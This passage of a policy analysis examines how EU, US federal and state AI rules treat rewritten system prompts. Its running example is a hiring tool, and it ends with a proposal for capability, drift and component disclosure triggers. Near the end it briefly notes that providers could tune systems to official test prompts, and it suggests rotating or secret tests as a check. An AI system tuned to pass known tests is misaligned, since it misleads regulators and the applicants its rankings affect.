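In July 2026 the EU postponed many of these duties. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow preparations in member states. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) lists employment among the areas that got extra time. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amended text, which contains the new dates.

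| Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Documentation of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, or 2 August 2027 for models released before then |
| Registration of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 on paper |
| Technical file and logs, Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Technical file and logs, Annex I systems | 2 August 2028 |
| Older high-risk systems for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

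Future of Life Institute's *Article 49* still gives 2 August 2026 as the registration date, because the amendments delay the first three sections of the chapter on high-risk systems and registration is in the fifth. But the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the first section and don't apply until December 2027. The registration database isn't open yet either. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reported that the Commission will probably not open it until the second half of 2027.

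Under the rule for older systems, some prompt changes could bring a system under the high-risk rules. If the supplier launched the hiring tool for private employers in November 2027, those rules would apply only after a significant change in its design. A dated manifest from the launch would help an authority decide whether the design had changed, though the Act doesn't require one.

### The technical file and the logs

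A supplier must write a technical file before it sells a high-risk system and keep the file up to date, under European Commission's *Article 11*. The list of contents in European Commission's *Annex IV* includes several items that bear on the configuration:

- the system's version and its relation to earlier versions
- the versions of relevant software, and any requirements for updating them
- pre-trained systems from other companies, and how the supplier used or modified them
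- changes that the supplier has planned in advance
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed
- relevant changes during the system's lifetime

The supplier could describe the new sentence about employment gaps under the last item. But Annex IV doesn't mention system prompts, and an inspector might find only an entry such as "version 3.2, improved scoring". The signatures on the test reports identify who takes responsibility for the tests. They needn't cover a hash of the tested system, so a signed report could have the same weakness as a model card.

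Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. That form could include a field for the hash of each component at little cost to suppliers. The Commission can also amend Annex IV to reflect technical progress, so it could require these hashes from all suppliers without a new act of the European Parliament.

The logging rule comes closer to what the hospital needs. *Article 12*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including those that help identify risks or situations that may result in a "substantial modification", the Act's term for certain unplanned changes. A new prompt could be such an event, so a careful supplier would log its hash and the time it went live.

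The Act leaves most of the log's contents open. It sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. Even this list omits the model version. Two suppliers of hiring tools could therefore both keep lawful logs even if only one recorded which prompt was used to rank an applicant.

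### The public register

The EU database will hold much less than the technical file. The fields in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* include the supplier's name, the system's trade name, its intended purpose, a short description of its inputs and logic, its status and the countries where it is available. The supplier must also give any "additional unambiguous reference" for identifying and tracing the system. A hash would fit here, but the annex doesn't require one, and a supplier might enter a product number that stays the same for years.

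The European Commission's *Article 49* also requires public authorities that use Annex III systems to register, with an exception for critical infrastructure. A public hospital would submit a link to the supplier's entry for the hiring tool and summaries of its own impact assessments. The link doesn't identify a version, so the hospital's entry can stay unchanged if the supplier rewrites the prompt.

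Most entries will be public and machine-readable, according to the European Commission's *Article 71*. This will help researchers find out which authorities use a product, but they won't be able to compare a running system with its entry, because the entry contains no technical value such as a hash.

A supplier that decides its Annex III system isn't high-risk must still register it. The 2026 amendments removed two items from these registration entries, including the summary of the supplier's reasons, so outsiders will see which legal exemption the supplier used but not why it thought the exemption applied.

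### When a new prompt is a substantial modification

The Act defines intended purpose by what the provider says the system is for, in its instructions, sales material and technical file. The definition of substantial modification builds on this. Put as a rule, a change to a system already in use is substantial if

`it was not planned in the first assessment AND (it affects compliance OR it changes the intended purpose)`

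The new sentence about employment gaps doesn't change the hiring tool's purpose of ranking applicants. But it may affect compliance with the Act's requirements on accuracy and the risk of discrimination. If the supplier hadn't planned the change, it would need evidence that the tool still met those requirements. Correcting a spelling mistake in the prompt would almost certainly not be a substantial change.

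A supplier can reduce the number of doubtful cases by describing planned changes in advance. For example, it might state in its technical file that it will update the list of job titles in the prompt every month and run the same 500 test applications each time. Those updates would then be part of the original assessment. A vague plan to "improve the prompt as needed" should not count, since nobody could have assessed changes that the supplier hadn't described.

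The European Commission advises that changes to a system over time have no legal effect in principle, but that a substantial modification may require a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For hiring tools, the supplier normally carries out this assessment itself, so even the strictest response to a change may not involve an outside tester.

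The hospital could also become responsible for the assessment. Under Article 25, a customer that substantially modifies a high-risk system legally becomes its provider. So does anyone who changes the intended purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. If the personnel department officially adopted its benefits chatbot to rank applicants, the hospital would probably take on a provider's duties, even though every hash still matched. It is less clear whether the same would apply if a single manager used the chatbot this way without authorisation.

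Under the 2026 amendments, the original provider must then explain known limitations, give technical access for testing and supply enough documentation to assess compliance. It can avoid these duties by clearly stating in advance that customers must not turn its product into a high-risk system. The seller of a benefits chatbot might well make such a statement.

Another amended rule could help the hiring tool's supplier get hashes from the company behind its model. The two companies must have a written agreement on the information and technical access that the supplier needs to comply, and failing to have one can now lead to a fine. The supplier could ask for a fixed snapshot, a cryptographic commitment to the weights and notice of changes. The Act doesn't list these items, so a small supplier may struggle to get them from a large AI company.

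For many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, the EU's AI Office can order access and explanations, require the provider to keep data, and inspect its premises. An inspector with a reason to look could compare the running prompt with the technical file, but the hospital gets no proof that the two matched during an individual session.

### The Code of Practice form

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for model developers to show that they comply with the Act. Its model documentation form is the only EU document discussed here that mentions a hash. In one field, the developer provides evidence of the model's authenticity, if available, such as a secure hash if it distributes the model's files or the web address of the service if it hosts the model.

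For a hosted model, a web address is a weaker identifier than the model name in a request. DeepSeek served successive models under the name `deepseek-chat`, which could all have had the same address. For hosted services, the form could reasonably replace the address with a commitment to the weights.

Developers who sign the code must update the form when relevant details change and keep earlier versions for ten years after the model's release. The form covers the acceptable use policy but has no separate field for a system prompt. That makes sense for a model that thousands of customers will use with their own prompts, but it means the form can't identify the configuration of a finished product like the hiring tool.

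As a guide, the Commission also treats someone who modifies a general-purpose model as its provider if the modification uses more than about a third of the computing power used to train the original. Writing a new prompt uses no training compute, so it does not meet this threshold, however much it changes the model's answers.

### US federal agencies

The United States has no general equivalent of the EU's technical file. Federal agencies follow memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, requires most agencies to publish a yearly inventory of their AI uses. The military and intelligence agencies have exemptions.

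The US government's combined AI inventory for 2024 listed more than 1,700 uses at 37 agencies when it was released. The agencies classed 227 of these as affecting people's rights or safety. M-25-21 later replaced those two categories with one, "high-impact". The new category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, including on access to employment.

An inventory of uses can show the public that a federal hospital uses AI to rank applicants, but it doesn't show which prompt is running, as a register of configurations would. A change made just after one yearly update might not appear for months, if at all. M-25-21 does require agencies to test high-impact systems before use, write an impact assessment and monitor the systems afterwards. If a federal hospital finds out about the new scoring sentence, it should therefore investigate it.

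OMB's companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, tells agencies to seek notice before a vendor adds new AI features or components. A rewritten prompt is arguably neither, so an agency that wants notice of prompt changes should require it in the contract.

OMB's memorandum M-26-04, from December 2025, covers purchases of large language models and requires agencies to request four things from the vendor: an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report problems. The executive order behind it lets vendors show transparency by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. It also directs OMB to avoid, where practicable, requiring vendors to disclose model weights. The order doesn't require a hash of the prompt or evidence that the vendor is using that prompt.

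### California, New York and Illinois

State laws on frontier AI cover the developers of the most capable models and mainly address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, requires a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report, which can be a system card, includes the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. The largest developers also include summaries of their risk assessments.

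SB 53 requires a transparency report for a substantially modified model, and a large developer must publish a justification when it materially changes its safety framework. Ristea and Mavroudis merge these duties when they write that the law requires developers to disclose and justify any substantial modification to an AI system. SB 53 doesn't require a hash or define "substantially modified", so a developer has to decide whether a new filter or system prompt counts as a substantial modification.

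New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, 2026) describes Illinois's law as the first in any state to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor with access to internal records could compare the tested snapshot with the one in service, but customers will benefit only if the audits cover that comparison and the results become public.

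### Following the rewritten prompt

If the supplier adds the sentence about employment gaps in January 2028, to a hiring tool that falls under the EU's high-risk rules, it should take these steps:

1. Check whether the technical file describes this change as a planned one.
2. Test its effect, for example with pairs of applications that are identical except for a two-year gap.
3. Decide whether the results affect compliance, and record the reasons.
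4. Update the technical file, and repeat the conformity assessment if the change is substantial.
5. Update the public entry if anything in it has changed, such as the declaration that the system complies.

The outcome depends heavily on the third step, which the supplier takes alone. An authority that later disagreed would need to know what the prompt was before and after the change.

| Regime | Does it cover the hiring tool? | Effect of the new sentence |
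|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, from December 2027, with exceptions for older systems | Updated file; perhaps a new assessment |
| EU Code of Practice | Only the general-purpose model inside it | Probably none, as the model is unchanged |
| US federal memoranda | Yes, if a federal agency relies on its rankings | Monitoring and review by the agency |
| California, New York and Illinois frontier laws | Probably not, since a hiring supplier is rarely a frontier developer | Probably none |

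A private American hospital could use the tool without any of these federal or frontier rules applying to the new prompt, though hiring discrimination laws, which concern the effect on applicants, would still apply. A receipt showing which prompt produced the ranking would help an applicant who brought a claim, but the rules in the table don't give applicants a right to one.

### Three triggers for disclosure

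Suppliers have a lot of discretion in interpreting "substantial" and "material". Abraham and Bucknall, who examined nine providers' disclosures, propose three triggers that are more specific, each with its own consequence.

| Trigger | What sets it off | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift on a set of benchmarks, a significant change in refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Full re-evaluation |
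| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Updated documentation |
| Component | A change to a system prompt, filter, retrieval system, routing policy, tool, computing budget or tokenizer | An entry in a disclosure log within a fixed period |

The new scoring sentence would set off the component trigger at once, whatever its effect. It would set off the drift trigger only if the test prompts included applications with employment gaps. A general set of questions about history and mathematics would probably miss it, just as it would have missed Grok's instruction about sources critical of Musk and Trump. The capability trigger would probably not apply, because the tool hasn't become better at anything dangerous.

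In this example, the change might be unfair to thousands of applicants without causing a large shift on a general benchmark, so the proposal's strongest consequence wouldn't follow. Abraham and Bucknall also link re-evaluation to Article 55 of the AI Act, which applies to general-purpose models with systemic risk, not to hiring tools. For high-risk systems, the triggers would work better if they used tests for each intended purpose. A shift in the scores of the paired job applications could then require a new assessment.

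Abraham and Bucknall offer their thresholds only as illustrations, and choosing actual ones would be difficult. A lower drift threshold would catch more harmful changes, but it would also flag more differences caused by server traffic and chance. Providers could tune their systems to the official test prompts, so Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or giving secret ones to trusted outsiders. They don't expect this to stop gaming entirely.

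Some triggers burden providers much more than others. Keeping a component log takes little work if the release software writes the entries. Running a fixed set of prompts after each release takes more, and a full safety evaluation can take specialists weeks. A sensible rule would therefore let providers make emergency repairs immediately and require the tests and explanation afterwards.

Component notices could easily overwhelm a regulator. Suppose 20 providers each change a component ten times a week and send a notice every time. The regulator would receive

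`20 × 10 × 52 = 10,400`

notices a year. At 15 minutes each, reading them would take 2,600 hours, more than one person's working year, and most would concern minor edits. Abraham and Bucknall propose a log, which avoids much of this problem if officials search it only when they investigate something. Providers could send direct notices for the few changes that affect safety results or the intended purpose.

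The proposal counts routing policies and computing budgets as components, and these may adjust automatically as demand rises. Logging every adjustment would produce the same kind of noise as OpenAI's 223 fingerprints for one model name. Providers should log the rule that controls the adjustments and its limits, and add a new entry when someone changes the rule.

Trade secrecy is a good reason to keep the text of a prompt out of a public log, but a provider could log a cryptographic commitment to the new text and give regulators the text itself in confidence. SB 53 takes a similar approach to the documents it requires developers to publish. A developer may remove trade secrets, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. Competitors would still learn how often a provider changes its filters, but that drawback seems small compared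 with the benefit to customers.

A provider's own log can also be incomplete, so outsiders need to be able to test the service. Abraham and Bucknall therefore propose legal protection for people who benchmark systems in good faith for research, auditing or regulation. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the provider within a set period. Notifying the provider after the test would be safer, because a provider that knows about a test in advance can prepare for it.

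The triggers are designed for hosted services, where one company controls what runs. If the hiring tool's supplier downloads an open-weight model and writes its own prompt, the model's developer can't know about the new sentence in that prompt. The duty to log it would have to fall on the supplier, which may be a company of five people with no safety team.
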